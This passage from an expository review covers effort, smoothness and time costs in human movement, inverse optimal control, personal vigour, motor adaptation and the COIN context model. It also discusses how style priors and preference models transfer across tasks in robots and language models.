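Guigon also objects that the theory needs a new controller for every task, even for each new arrangement of targets, and that the relative weights of effort and accuracy are hard to measure. He proposes a single "universal" controller whose cost function never changes. The task only sets the goal that the movement must reach. This goal updates about eight times a second, and the controller always computes a smooth movement that would reach the current goal in 0.28 seconds. A slow movement is then a series of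 short reaches, each cut off when the goal updates.

In simulations, this controller reproduced pointing, drawing and rhythmic movement, along with isochrony and the power laws. Guigon describes the theory as having no free parameters, although the value of 0.28 seconds depends partly on how researchers filter their recordings. Each task also needs its own sequence of goals. The theory keeps the cost function fixed by putting everything task-specific into the goals, much as a designer might keep a style score fixed and change only the task reward.

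### Inferring the cost from the movement

The studies so far started with a cost and calculated the movement. Inverse optimal control works in the other direction. Researchers record a movement, assume that it is optimal, and look for the cost function that would produce it. They usually write the total cost as a weighted sum of candidates:

C = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

A computer tries a set of weights, calculates the best movement for them, compares it with the recording and adjusts the weights. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them doesn't change the best movement.

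Ordinary reaches are poorly suited to this method because minimum jerk, minimum torque change and minimum variance all predict nearly the same movement. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues therefore chose a task in which the predictions differ (*Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, 2011). Twenty people sat in front of a vertical bar 2.5 metres high, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip at any height they chose. Each person made 20 movements from each of five starting postures, for a total of 2,000.

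Nobody had told the participants where to touch the bar, but 18 of the 20 behaved consistently, and the preferred height depended on the starting posture. Berret and colleagues considered eight costs, including the jerk of the hand, the torque at the joints, the change in torque and the neural effort. Two kinds of cost accounted for most of the total:

- Mechanical energy, measured as the absolute work done by the joint torques, contributed about 40% on average.
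- Joint smoothness, measured by the acceleration and jerk of the joint angles, contributed about 35%.

These percentages are shares of the total cost, not the weights. Comparing the weights directly would be misleading because the costs have different units. The weight on energy was roughly ten times the weight on joint acceleration, but the two contributed similar amounts to the total.

Fifteen people clearly fitted this mixture. For the two who behaved inconsistently, the method found no contribution from energy, which makes sense because someone who touches the bar at arbitrary heights isn't saving energy. Its predictions for these two were also among the least accurate.

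Berret and colleagues then fixed the ratio at ten to one for everyone and compared the mixture with each cost on its own. Joint smoothness alone predicted the height of the touch best, with an average error of about 5 cm, against 8 cm for the mixture, 11 cm for energy and 23 cm for neural effort. But the mixture matched the shape of the paths best overall. From two of the postures, people's fingers passed slightly above the straight line to the bar. Joint smoothness predicted a path well below the line, energy one too far above it, and the mixture came close to the real path.

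The mixture had an advantage in this comparison because its weights came from the same recordings. The method couldn't include Harris and Wolpert's explanation, minimum variance, because its model of the arm has no noise. The results therefore favour the mixture over the other candidates compared but don't rule out minimum variance.

### Weights that change during a jump

A reach lasts less than a second and has one aim, but a person who jumps has to push off, prepare the legs in the air and absorb the landing. In *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020) let the cost function's weights change during the movement. They recorded nearly 800 standing jumps by 22 people to targets at 55, 70 and 85% of each person's maximum distance.

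Westermann and colleagues inferred the weights from recorded movements without calculating a new movement for every set of weights. If a movement is optimal, no small change to it can lower the total cost, so the weighted changes in the separate costs must cancel. For example, if a small change raises one cost by 2 and lowers another by 1, the second cost must have twice the weight of the first. The team solved for the weights of 17 costs in this way, using a 0.2-second window that they moved along each recording.

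The weights shifted in a similar order in most jumps. Around takeoff, the largest weights were on the height of the body's centre of mass and its forward speed relative to the toes. In flight, the forward speed of the toes had the largest weight. Just before landing, the vertical speed of the toes or the body's kinetic energy became important, and after landing the height of the centre of mass became important again. As jump distance increased, the weight on height fell and the weight on forward speed rose.

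The weights are less certain than this orderly sequence suggests, because they depend on how the costs are scaled. Westermann and colleagues put the costs on a common scale using the range of each cost during flight. When they used the whole jump, the takeoff or the landing instead, a single cost usually dominated and most of the others became negligible.

A fixed cost function might also appear to change. In optimal feedback control, the best response at any moment depends on all the costs still to come. Someone about to land should move their feet differently from someone who has just taken off, even if the aim throughout is to land safely on the target. A researcher who analyses the movement 0.2 seconds at a time could mistake this difference for a change in the cost function.

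Researchers now use changing weights for simple reaches too. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines seven candidate costs, whose weights can differ between phases of the movement. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) questions whether a single universal cost function is realistic. It also warns that inverse optimal control is very sensitive to measurement noise and to errors in the model of the body.

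### Could a mixture of costs ever be wrong?

Seven costs in four phases give 28 weights, and a model with that much freedom can fit many movements, whatever produced them. Berret and colleagues acknowledge that a theory in which the brain combines different objectives for each task could explain almost every experimental fact and might be impossible to falsify.

Another difficulty is that inverse optimal control treats every recorded movement as the best one for some cost, so it can't easily distinguish a different cost function from less skill at minimising the same one. In a study of watchmaking, *An inverse optimization approach to understand human acquisition of kinematic coordination*, ten first-year students and five more experienced people inserted a spring into a watch. The researchers interpreted the differences between the groups as a change in the cost function's weights, but the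 students might have had the same cost function as the more experienced people and been worse at minimising it.

A mixture becomes testable if the weights from one task have to predict another. Take an invented example in which w is the weight on energy relative to roughness, the opposite of smoothness:

| Task | Movement | Energy | Roughness | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 5 | 2w + 5 |
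| 1 | B | 4 | 2 | 4w + 2 |
| 2 | C | 3 | 6 | 3w + 6 |
| 2 | D | 6 | 2 | 6w + 2 |

Someone who chooses A in the first task must have a w above 1.5. In the second task, C has the lower cost whenever w is above 1.33, so the same person should choose C. If the person chooses D, no fixed weight can explain both choices. A researcher who estimates w separately for each task would not notice the contradiction.

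The bar experiment tested the older costs in this way. Researchers had developed them mainly to explain reaches to a point, and several failed the test. Minimum torque change often got even the direction of the movement wrong. Minimum hand jerk predicted a straight path to the nearest point on the bar, but people's paths were generally curved, and the cost fitted them only moderately well. A cost based on the shortest path through the space of arm postures, which researchers had tested on free reaches in three dimensions, carried over better.

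Berret and colleagues also tested their mixture on reaches to a fixed point, and report that it predicted those movements accurately. The result is encouraging, but the test is not very demanding, because many cost functions already predict such reaches well. They also cite an earlier study that found evidence for both energy and joint acceleration costs in walking. This suggests that different movements combine the same costs, though not necessarily in the same proportions.

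A 2026 study, *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, uses a more ambitious design. People first moved their wrist alone, and the researchers inferred a cost of time from how duration increased with the size of the movement when there was no resistance. Slower movements involve less effort and less jerk, so without a cost of time the model would favour moving as slowly as possible. The researchers then used the data from people moving alone to predict how pairs would move together. Because the cost of time was set without data from the pairs, the pairs' behaviour could show that the model was wrong.

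Predicting movements across very different tasks would require knowing how the weights change. Berret and colleagues suggest that costs related to the body, such as energy and joint smoothness, are deeply rooted, while costs related to the task are flexible. But they expect the weights on even the bodily costs to vary. They expect energy to count for less when someone jumps as high as possible, while joint smoothness still matters because it protects against injury. If they are right, a cost function learned from reaching would contain the right terms for jumping but would give energy too much weight, so the predicted jump would be too low.

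## Do people carry a style or a learned habit from one movement to another?

Nearly everyone slows down in tight curves, but some people take the same curve faster than others. Such differences between people are closer to the everyday meaning of style. People also learn new habits, such as aiming a little to the left to correct for a faulty computer mouse. Researchers can measure a personal style or a new habit in one movement and then look for it in another.

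### Vigour as a personal style

Vigour is a person's speed relative to other people who move the same distance. The distance has to be the same because everyone moves faster when they have further to go. *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction* uses this score:

v = Σ T̄(A)² / Σ [T(A) · T̄(A)]

T(A) is the person's average time for a movement of size A, T̄(A) is the group's average, and the sums cover all the sizes in the experiment. Someone who takes 80% of the group's average time at every size scores 1/0.8, or 1.25.

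Berret, Castanier and colleagues (2018), in *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement*, examined how stable vigour is. They asked 38 people to point at large targets at a comfortable pace, keeping the arm straight and turning only the shoulder. The ten movement sizes ranged from 5 to 95 degrees. Duration rose almost linearly with size, from about 0.67 seconds for the smallest movement to 1.39 seconds for the largest. Average speed varied widely between people, from 20 to 84 degrees per second.

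Differences between people accounted for 72% of the variation in vigour. Another 11% came from differences between a person's sessions, and 17% from differences between blocks of movements within a session. With this split, a person's scores from two sessions would correlate at about 0.72 across people. So vigour is fairly stable, but this experiment measured it in only one kind of movement.

The study of paired movement varied the effort instead, adding two levels of resistance while its 20 participants were still moving alone. Participants slowed down as resistance increased, but those who were fast without it were generally still fast with it. Vigour scores correlated above 0.71 across the three conditions, and differences between people accounted for 81% of the variation.

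### From the arm to the legs and eyes

A style carries over less easily between parts of the body, which differ in their muscles, weight and controlling nerve pathways. *Movement Vigor as a Traitlike Attribute of Individuality* (Reppert, Rigas and colleagues, 2018) compared movements of the eyes, head and arm. People who moved their heads fast also moved their arms fast, but eye speed was not strongly related to either. The fast movers were as accurate as the slow ones, so they were not simply trading accuracy for speed.

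*Vigor of reaching, walking, and gazing movements* (Labaune, Deroche and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in 20 people. Vigour in one arm was highly correlated with vigour in the other. People who reached faster also tended to walk faster, although this relationship was weaker. The speed of their saccades, the quick eye movements between targets, was unrelated to how fast they reached or walked.

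One possible reason is that the eyes were reacting to targets that suddenly appeared, whereas people decide for themselves when to walk or reach. In *La vigueur des saccades oculaires de différentes natures*, Labaune, Deroche and Berret therefore compared reflexive saccades with voluntary ones in 30 people and found a correlation of 0.41. They suggest that voluntary saccades would also be unrelated to limb movements, but they did not measure limb movements. With that correlation, the two kinds of saccade share only about 17% of their variation, so one could still be related to limb movements even if the other is not.

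People have individual styles of eye movement. The review *Perceptual-motor styles* describes an experiment in which researchers took 21 measurements of eye movement from each of 1,058 people. When they retested 105 of them about 20 days later, the measurements were distinctive enough to identify individuals. A style can therefore be stable over time without carrying over to another part of the body.

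Some features of a movement, such as its tempo, also carry over better than others, such as the shape drawn. Zarandi, Stucchi and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the preferred hand on drawing movement*, had 40 people draw ellipses with each hand. At normal speed, the correlation between hands was 0.94 for the time per ellipse and 0.87 for peak speed, but only 0.38 for the ellipse's elongation, which was not statistically significant. The shapes matched better when people drew slowly.

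Caution, like speed, may carry over. In *Keeping Safe*, people who steered their hand further around obstacles when grasping something also spent more time looking at obstacles when walking through a cluttered hallway. Because these behaviours are different, people may be carrying over a concern about collisions rather than a particular way of moving.

### One cost of time for many movements

A personal cost of time could explain why the same people are fast at several things. In a simplified, invented version, the costs of effort and time for a movement lasting T seconds add up to

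C(T) = a/T + g·T

where a depends on the movement and the body, and g is how much the person minds spending time. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best duration:

T = √(a/g)

If two people have similar bodies but one has four times the other's g, the person with the higher g takes half as long over every movement, whatever the value of a. The same high g would then make that person faster at both reaching and walking. This would be a good example of a style prior that transfers, because the preference stays the same while the duration changes with the task.

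Under the same formula, speed alone is not enough to identify the preference, because someone with a heavier arm and a larger g can move at the same speed as someone with a lighter arm and a smaller g. Berret and colleagues therefore used a more detailed model of the arm to estimate each person's cost of time separately from the effort.

The evidence for what explains this cost of time is weak. Neither the arm's rotational inertia nor the person's impulsivity significantly predicted vigour. Proneness to boredom did, but it explained only 11% of the differences between people. Chance alone would produce a relationship that strong about once in 26 tests, and the researchers tested three traits. The results for the eyes are also evidence against a single cost of time for the whole body.

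Vigour also depends on the situation. In *Précis of Vigor*, Shadmehr and Ahmed (2021) write that people reach faster for a chocolate bar they like, and that their eyes move faster towards something they associate with a reward and more slowly when they are tired. *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* reports that people reached more vigorously when a reward was more likely, and adjusted their speed mid-movement when they learned whether they had won.

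People also change their vigour when they move with someone else. In the study of paired movement, a virtual elastic band linked the wrists of two people as they moved to the same targets. Both partners moved faster than they had alone, and the slower partner sped up more. The slower partner's vigour still best predicted how fast a pair would be compared with other pairs. The study had only ten pairs, but the result illustrates the general pattern that a person's speed varies with the circumstances, while their position relative to other people is more stable. A robot that copied a brisk person's speed from one task to another would therefore not imitate them well. It would have to be brisk by the standards of each task.

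### Habits learned in the laboratory

A new habit has an advantage over a lifelong style, because the experimenter knows exactly when and where the person learned it. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, asked eight people to make 10 cm reaches while holding the handle of a robot arm. The robot pushed on the hand with a force that depended on its velocity:

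f_x = −10.1 v_x − 11.2 v_y

f_y = −11.2 v_x + 11.1 v_y

Forces are in newtons and velocities in metres per second. For example, a hand moving along the x-axis at 0.5 m/s met about 5 newtons of resistance and a sideways push of 5.6 newtons.

At first, the force bent people's movements into hooks. After about a thousand reaches, their paths were nearly straight again. The experimenters then sometimes switched the force off without warning, and the paths bent in the opposite direction. This after-effect shows that people had learned to predict the force and push against it. If they had only stiffened their arms, their paths would have stayed straight.

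The experimenters next moved each person so that the hand worked in a different place, with the shoulder turned by about 45 degrees. The after-effects still appeared, although nobody had felt the force there. So people had not just memorised which push went with each arm position.

In the new area, people might still expect the same force on the hand, as when stirring a can of paint that someone has moved to another part of the table. Or they might expect the same turning forces at the shoulder and elbow, which would push the hand in a different direction because the arm had turned. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi designed two force fields that were almost identical in the training area (correlation 0.99) but almost unrelated in the new area (0.12).

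All eight people did better in the new area with the joint-based field than with the hand-based field. One person's paths there correlated with normal movement at 0.91 in the joint-based field and 0.62 in the hand-based field. That person had trained in the hand-based field, so the habit carried over in a form that didn't fit how that field behaved.

Berniker, Franklin and colleagues (2013), in *Motor learning of novel dynamics is not represented in a single global coordinate system*, repeated the design but did not reproduce the result, finding no clear advantage for a rule based on the joints or one based on the hand. In a separate experiment, nine people learned the force field in one posture and then moved in 15 postures that differed at the shoulder, elbow and wrist. No single rule explained the forces they produced. A mixture of rules fitted better, as did models in which the habit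 faded with distance from the place of training.

Some of the habit carried over in both experiments, but the results differ on what form it takes. That form affects where the habit will help. A habit tied to the joints is useful when the arm meets the same load in a new posture, but it can make movements worse when the force stays the same in space.

### How far a correction spreads

Experiments that change what people see show more precisely how a habit spreads. In *Learning of Visuomotor Transformations for Vectorial Planning of Reaching Trajectories* (Krakauer, Pine and colleagues, 2000), people controlled a cursor with a hand they could not see. For some, the cursor moved 1.5 times as far as usual, and for others it moved in a direction 30 degrees anticlockwise of the hand, so they had to aim clockwise of the target to hit it.

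With one target, people learned both changes about equally well, correcting 89% of the change in distance and 81% of the rotation by the end of training. The researchers then tested other targets with the cursor hidden, so that people couldn't learn anything new from their mistakes. The table shows the correction at the new targets as a percentage of the correction at the trained ones.

| What people learned | Where the researchers tested it | How much carried over |
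|---|---|---|
| Change in distance, one target | Other distances and directions | About the same amount to all of them |
| Rotation, one direction | Other distances in that direction | About the same amount to all of them |
| Rotation, one direction | Other directions | Less and less, with a steep drop as the angle grew |
| Rotation, two directions 45° apart | Midway between the two | 83% |
| Rotation, four directions | 22.5° from a trained direction | 84% |
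| Rotation, eight directions | Midway between neighbouring directions | All of it |

Training in two directions gave 83% transfer to the test direction, while training in eight gave complete transfer. In both cases, the nearest trained directions were 22.5 degrees away on either side, so the additional directions helped even though they were further away. This suggests that people had moved from learning separate corrections to learning something closer to a general rule.

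Krakauer and colleagues also tested a new arm posture, using a larger rotation of 60 degrees. People corrected about 50 degrees in the training posture and about 55 degrees with the shoulder turned by 45 degrees. The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for a known bias in the new posture. If people had learned a pattern of joint movements, their hands would have gone about 45 degrees further clockwise in the new posture. They had instead learned a direction in space, unlike the people who learned the force field in 1994.

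In a later study, *Visuomotor Learning Generalizes Around the Intended Movement*, Day, Roemmich and colleagues (2016) asked people to say where they were aiming while they adapted to a rotated cursor. The learning spread around the direction in which they aimed, not the direction in which their hand moved. Two people who make the same movement may therefore carry a habit over to different movements if they were aiming in different directions.

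### Learning what a family of tasks has in common

Training in one direction spreads poorly partly because it leaves the rule uncertain. Suppose the cursor follows any linear rule:

cursor_x = p·x + q·y

cursor_y = r·x + s·y

where x and y describe the movement of the hand. One movement supplies two equations, but the rule has four unknowns. If the person already knows that the rule is a rotation by an angle θ, then p = s = cos θ, q = −sin θ and r = sin θ. Only θ is unknown, and one movement is enough to find it.

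*Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning* (Braun, Aertsen and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people learn restrictions of this kind. Participants practised with a cursor whose rotation changed at random every few movements, so no correction worked for long. They still learned new rotations faster afterwards, and learning one rotation interfered much less than usual with learning the opposite one. When they had to search for a correction, they mainly tried changes that would correct a rotation.

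This is structural learning, in which people learn how the tasks in a family vary and so have less to find out about each new one. It differs from the transfer of vigour or an after-effect in that a person's first attempt at a new rotation may be no better than anyone else's, but the next few attempts improve more quickly. The advantage also depends on the new task belonging to the same family, so experience with rotations does not help if the cursor starts to mirror the hand.

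Varied training doesn't always make a learned correction transfer more widely. In *Generalization of Stochastic Visuomotor Rotations*, people practised moving in one direction under a rotation whose size varied, by a different amount in each of three conditions. The amount of variation affected how fast and how much they adapted, but in every condition the correction stayed close to the trained direction. In the experiments by Krakauer and colleagues, which varied the direction of movement, the correction did spread to new directions.

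### Deciding whether an old habit applies

People can retain a learned habit but not use it because they think it doesn't apply. Kluzik, Diedrichsen and colleagues (2008), in *Reach Adaptation*, taught people to reach against a robot's force, then let them watch as the handle was detached from the robot. When people reached with the detached handle, the after-effect was only 40% as large as when the motors switched off without warning. It was 60% as large if the force had increased gradually during training. People more easily mistake a gradual change for a change in their own arm, which would still affect their movements in the next task.

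Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, turned this idea into a mathematical model called COIN. A context is a situation that calls for its own correction, such as holding a particular tool. The model keeps a separate memory for each context and goes through the same steps in every movement:

1. It estimates how likely each context is, based on what usually follows what and on any cues, such as the look of the tool. It always leaves some probability for a context it has never met.
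2. It averages the corrections stored in the memories, giving each a weight equal to the probability of its context. This average is the correction it makes.
3. It compares the result of the movement with what each context would have predicted, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule: the new probability of a context is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how well it predicted the result.
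4. It updates every memory in proportion to the new probability of its context. If none of the known contexts explains the result well, it starts a new memory.

In an invented example, the model has two memories, one for a cursor rotated by 30 degrees and one for a normal cursor. It gives them probabilities of 20% and 80%, so it corrects by 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 0, or 6 degrees. The cursor is actually rotated by 24 degrees. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, this result is about 15 times more likely under the first memory than under the second. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the first memory from 20% to 79%.

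Suppose that a memory would move a fifth of the way towards the result if its context were certain. The first memory drops from 30 to about 29 degrees, and the second rises from 0 to about 1. If the probabilities stay the same for the next movement, the correction will be about 23 degrees. An observer would see someone learn 17 degrees in a single attempt, but most of this apparent learning would come from the person changing their mind about which habit to use, because neither memory changed by more than about one degree.

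The model explains an otherwise puzzling experiment. Heald and colleagues had people practise at length against one force field, then briefly against the opposite field, until the correction for the first seemed to have disappeared. The robot then guided the hand along a straight path and measured how hard people pushed sideways. People gradually began to push again in the way that suited the first field. Researchers had seen this before and could explain it with two learning processes, one fast and one slow.

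In another version, people briefly experienced the first field again near the start of this last stage. The old correction returned strongly and lasted for a long time. Anything a fast process learned from those few movements would have decayed quickly. In COIN, the movements are evidence that the first context is back, so the model again uses the memory it kept for that context.

In the model, people relearn faster for a similar reason, because they consider a context more likely if they have met it before. Avraham, Morehead and colleagues (2021), in *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects on explicit and implicit learning processes*, found that people adapted to a rotated cursor faster the second time only because they deliberately aimed elsewhere sooner. The automatic part of their adaptation was weaker than before, which a greater expectation of the old context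 doesn't predict by itself.

Simpler mechanisms might also explain some effects of context. Avraham, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules*, paired neutral sounds and lights with errors in reaching. The cues came to alter people's next movements, much as a tone comes to trigger a blink after it has repeatedly come before a puff of air to the eye. When two cues had appeared together, people who responded more to one responded less to the other, as theories of conditioning predict. A habit might therefore appear in a new task because something there resembles an old cue, even if the person has no good reason to think the old context has returned.

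## When should one style prior serve many tasks, in principle?

People who reach quickly also tend to walk quickly, but a correction they learn while reaching in one direction weakens when they reach in other directions. Simple mathematics can show what makes a machine's style carry over to new tasks. The worked examples in this section use invented numbers.

### When the style and the task disagree

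Suppose a robot has to choose a speed v for carrying things. The task goes best at v_task. The style prior favours v_style, which is the same in every task. The robot minimises the total loss

(v − v_task)² + α(v − v_style)²

where α is the weight on style. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best speed:

v = (v_task + α · v_style) / (1 + α)

With α = 0.5 and v_style = 0.3 m/s, a task that needs 0.4 m/s gets 0.37 m/s, for a task loss of 0.0011. A task that needs 1.2 m/s gets 0.9 m/s, for a task loss of 0.09. The second loss is 81 times as large because the task is nine times as far from the preferred style and the loss grows with the square of that distance. A style prior can therefore seem to add almost no task loss on the tasks its designers tried, then add a large loss on the first task that is very different.

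A style that affects only the aspects of behaviour the task leaves free does not worsen task performance, whatever the value of α, as in the earlier examples of the raised elbow and the two effectors.

When style and task conflict, the designer can decide in advance which should give way. *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the task first. Its method looks for the best style among policies that keep at least a set fraction of the best task score. It first trains on the task alone to estimate that best score, then adds the style reward. The weight on the task rises when the task score drops below this minimum and falls when the score is above it.

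In these experiments, a simulated humanoid learned its style from demonstrations rather than preferences, using recordings of walking on flat ground. When style made up a fixed half of the total weight, the humanoid imitated the recordings well but failed on stairs and stepping stones. With the adjustable weight, it did about as well on these tasks as a humanoid trained without any style.

Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, chose the opposite order, seeking the best task score among the policies that show the style most fully. They accept that a crawling character may never be as fast as a running one. They defined styles with short programs that label recorded movement, for example as slow or fast. In nearly all their simulated environments, adding the task reward raised the task score without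 weakening the style.

The table applies the three rules to the carrying robot.

| Rule | Task needs 0.4 m/s | Task needs 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, α = 0.5 | 0.37 m/s, task loss 0.0011 | 0.90 m/s, task loss 0.09 |
| Task first, with a task loss of at most 0.01 | 0.30 m/s, task loss 0.01 | 1.10 m/s, task loss 0.01 |
| Style first | 0.30 m/s, task loss 0.01 | 0.30 m/s, task loss 0.81 |

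Putting the style first works better when the style is a broad category. If the style were "below 0.5 m/s" instead of exactly 0.3 m/s, the first task would lose nothing, though the second would still lose 0.49. The right order also depends on why the style matters. The style should come first if the robot should be slow because people are nearby, but the task should come first if the robot only has to look natural.

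In a language model, it is harder to tell which changes don't affect the task. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) estimates this for safety training. The method calculates a gradient for each of several small datasets, on reasoning and coding for example. Each gradient is the direction of change in the network's weights that most affects performance on that dataset. The method then removes the part of each safety update that lies in these directions. If the only such direction were (1, 0), an update of (3, 2) would become (0, 2). For small updates, performance on those datasets should hardly change, but the method doesn't protect abilities that none of the datasets measures.

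### When the prior makes the right action unlikely

When the style prior is a probability distribution, the best policy is proportional to π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β), as in the example of curt and warm answers, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. In a task with many steps, the expected future reward minus future penalties replaces r.

Suppose a new task needs an action that has probability 0.001 under the prior and earns 1 more reward than any other action. With β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the action's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the best policy chooses it about 96% of the time. With β = 0.5, the factor is e², or about 7.4, and the best policy chooses it less than 1% of the time.

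The formula also shows how large the reward advantage has to be. For an action with prior probability p, the policy chooses it half the time when the advantage is

β · ln((1 − p)/p)

An action must have an advantage of 6.9β if its prior probability is one in a thousand and 13.8β if it is one in a million, so the required advantage only doubles even though the action is a thousand times rarer. A prior can therefore strongly favour one style and still serve an unusual task, as long as it gives some probability to the actions that task requires.

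Theoretical work often makes this an explicit condition. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if π₀ gives every action some probability, so does the best policy. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), on software agents that use websites, assumes a minimum probability for every action. *Parrot* (2020) achieves something similar by making the prior an invertible function that turns random numbers into useful actions, so every action has an input that produces it.

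Even so, a policy that learns by trial and error has to try an action before it can learn that the action earns a reward. If it starts from the prior, it will try an action with a prior probability of one in a thousand about once in a thousand attempts. The formula describes the best policy, which training may take a long time to reach.

Lowering β makes rare actions easier to choose, but according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a very small β tends to make a language model concentrate on a few outputs when its network can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) relates the best penalty strength to the quality of the starting model. Staying close to a capable model preserves variety and helps with new problems, whereas staying close to a weak one holds back learning. A prior can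 be good for one task and weak for another, so the same β may not suit every task.

Tirumala and colleagues found that the best prior for a given set of tasks is the average of the policies for the separate tasks, each weighted by how likely that task is given what has happened so far. Suppose ten tasks are equally common and nothing so far distinguishes them, but nine require action A next and the tenth requires action B. The best shared prior gives A a probability of 90% and B a probability of 10%. A policy that always takes A has a KL divergence from this prior of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. For a policy that always takes B, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3, so the penalty is about 22 times as large. The prior gives no probability to action C, which an eleventh task might need.

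### How much the preferred style differs between tasks

One style may also be wrong for many tasks because people want different things in each. Designers with only a few judgements about a new task then have to decide how much to rely on preferences from other tasks.

Suppose they want to know the preferred speed in the new task. Each viewer's judgement has a random error with variance σ², so the average of n judgements has an error variance of σ²/n. The designers could instead use the average preferred speed across many other tasks. The error variance of this shared estimate is τ², which measures how much the preferred speed differs between tasks. If they give the shared estimate a weight of w and the new judgements a weight of 1 − w, the expected squared error is

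w²τ² + (1 − w)²σ²/n

and the best weight is

w = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + τ²)

Insurers use the same kind of formula to set premiums for a group with few past claims. The table shows the results for σ² = 1 and n = 5.

| Difference between tasks, τ² | Best weight on the shared estimate | Error with the new judgements alone | Error with the shared estimate alone | Error with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
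| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The shared estimate is far more useful than five new judgements when tasks differ little, but using it alone is four times worse than ignoring it when they differ a lot. It also matters less as judgements accumulate. In the first row, its best weight falls from 0.8 with five judgements to 0.17 with 100.

If there are no judgements about the new task, the designers have to rely on the shared estimate. Its error can't fall below τ², however many judgements they collect on other tasks, but it gets closer to τ² if they spread those judgements over more tasks. With τ² = 0.05, 500 judgements on a single task leave an error of about 0.10 on a new one, because the training task may itself be unusual. Five judgements on each of 100 tasks reduce the error to about 0.05. Data from one task also can't show how large τ² is, so the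 designers wouldn't know which row of the table applies.

Researchers have studied the effect of a wrong assumption about τ² in the bandit problem, a simpler setting in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. *Asymptotically Optimal Problem-Dependent Bandit Policies for Transfer Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which data from an earlier task reduced losses when they were accurate enough about the inferior options. The algorithm in *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) is given a limit on how much the two tasks can differ. If the limit is slightly wrong, the total loss still grows only with the logarithm of time, but faster than with a correct limit. A designer who believes that tasks are similar can therefore tolerate a small error in that belief, but the analysis treats a badly wrong limit as a separate case.

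### What people's choices leave open

The examples so far assume that the designers know what kind of thing people prefer and only have to measure it. But people's choices between videos can fit several preferences equally well.

Suppose a robot carries a full cup at 0.3 m/s in one video and 0.6 m/s in another. It spills 3 ml in the first and 6 ml in the second, and most viewers prefer the first. One preference model scores each video at −10 times the robot's speed in m/s, and another scores it at −1 times the spill in ml. Both models score the videos −3 and −6, so both predict that 95% of viewers will choose the first.

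The robot then carries a closed bottle, which can't spill. The first model still predicts that 95% of viewers will prefer the slower robot, and the second predicts 50%. The viewers may have liked slowness for itself or only because it kept the floor dry. More videos of full cups won't show which if faster robots always spill more. The designers need a video in which a slow robot spills or a fast one doesn't, or they need comparisons from another task.

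Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this problem for language models. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, but this is harmless for choosing an answer, because the differences determine which answer to a given prompt scores highest. Confusing two features that usually occur together is more serious, because it can change which answer scores highest when an answer has one feature without the other.

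They tested this with answers that had ratings for truthfulness and for following instructions. A formula chose the better answer in each pair, giving truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instructions three quarters. The researchers varied how closely the two ratings were correlated in the training data and then tested the preference models on pairs in which the correlation was negative:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new pairs like the training data | Accuracy when the correlation was negative |
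|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. An ordinary test on held-out data would have shown almost no problem, even at a correlation of 0.9. The correlation was 0.63 in the full dataset these answers came from, so the third row is close to realistic.

A preference model for robots can have the same fault despite high accuracy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a preference model for a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. The model learned from more than 52,000 comparisons, again generated by a formula, and predicted new ones with 97.6% accuracy. But nearly all the examples showed the spoon in front of the face. The model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which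 becomes negative and keeps falling once the spoon passes the mouth. A robot trained on this score moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. It succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for a robot trained on the true reward, yet the preference model scored it more than twice as high.

Both experiments had a single source of choices. In real data, people with different aims may also bring different tasks. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated one group that cared about helpfulness and wrote requests for help, and another that cared about harmlessness and wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When the groups' prompts didn't overlap, the preference models correctly predicted fewer than 55% of each group's choices on the other group's prompts. Their accuracy improved as the overlap increased. Likewise, if people chose a warm tone in conversations about their troubles,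 a developer might learn little from those choices about what they, or programmers, want from a coding assistant.

Training on several tasks can separate a style from the task in which it first appeared. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, tested this with a simulated robot arm and a very simple style, moving at a set speed. They used demonstrations, not preferences. The demonstrators were robots trained to move at that speed, so the desired style was identical in every task and τ² was zero. The learning method was also given the task reward, so it only had to learn the style.

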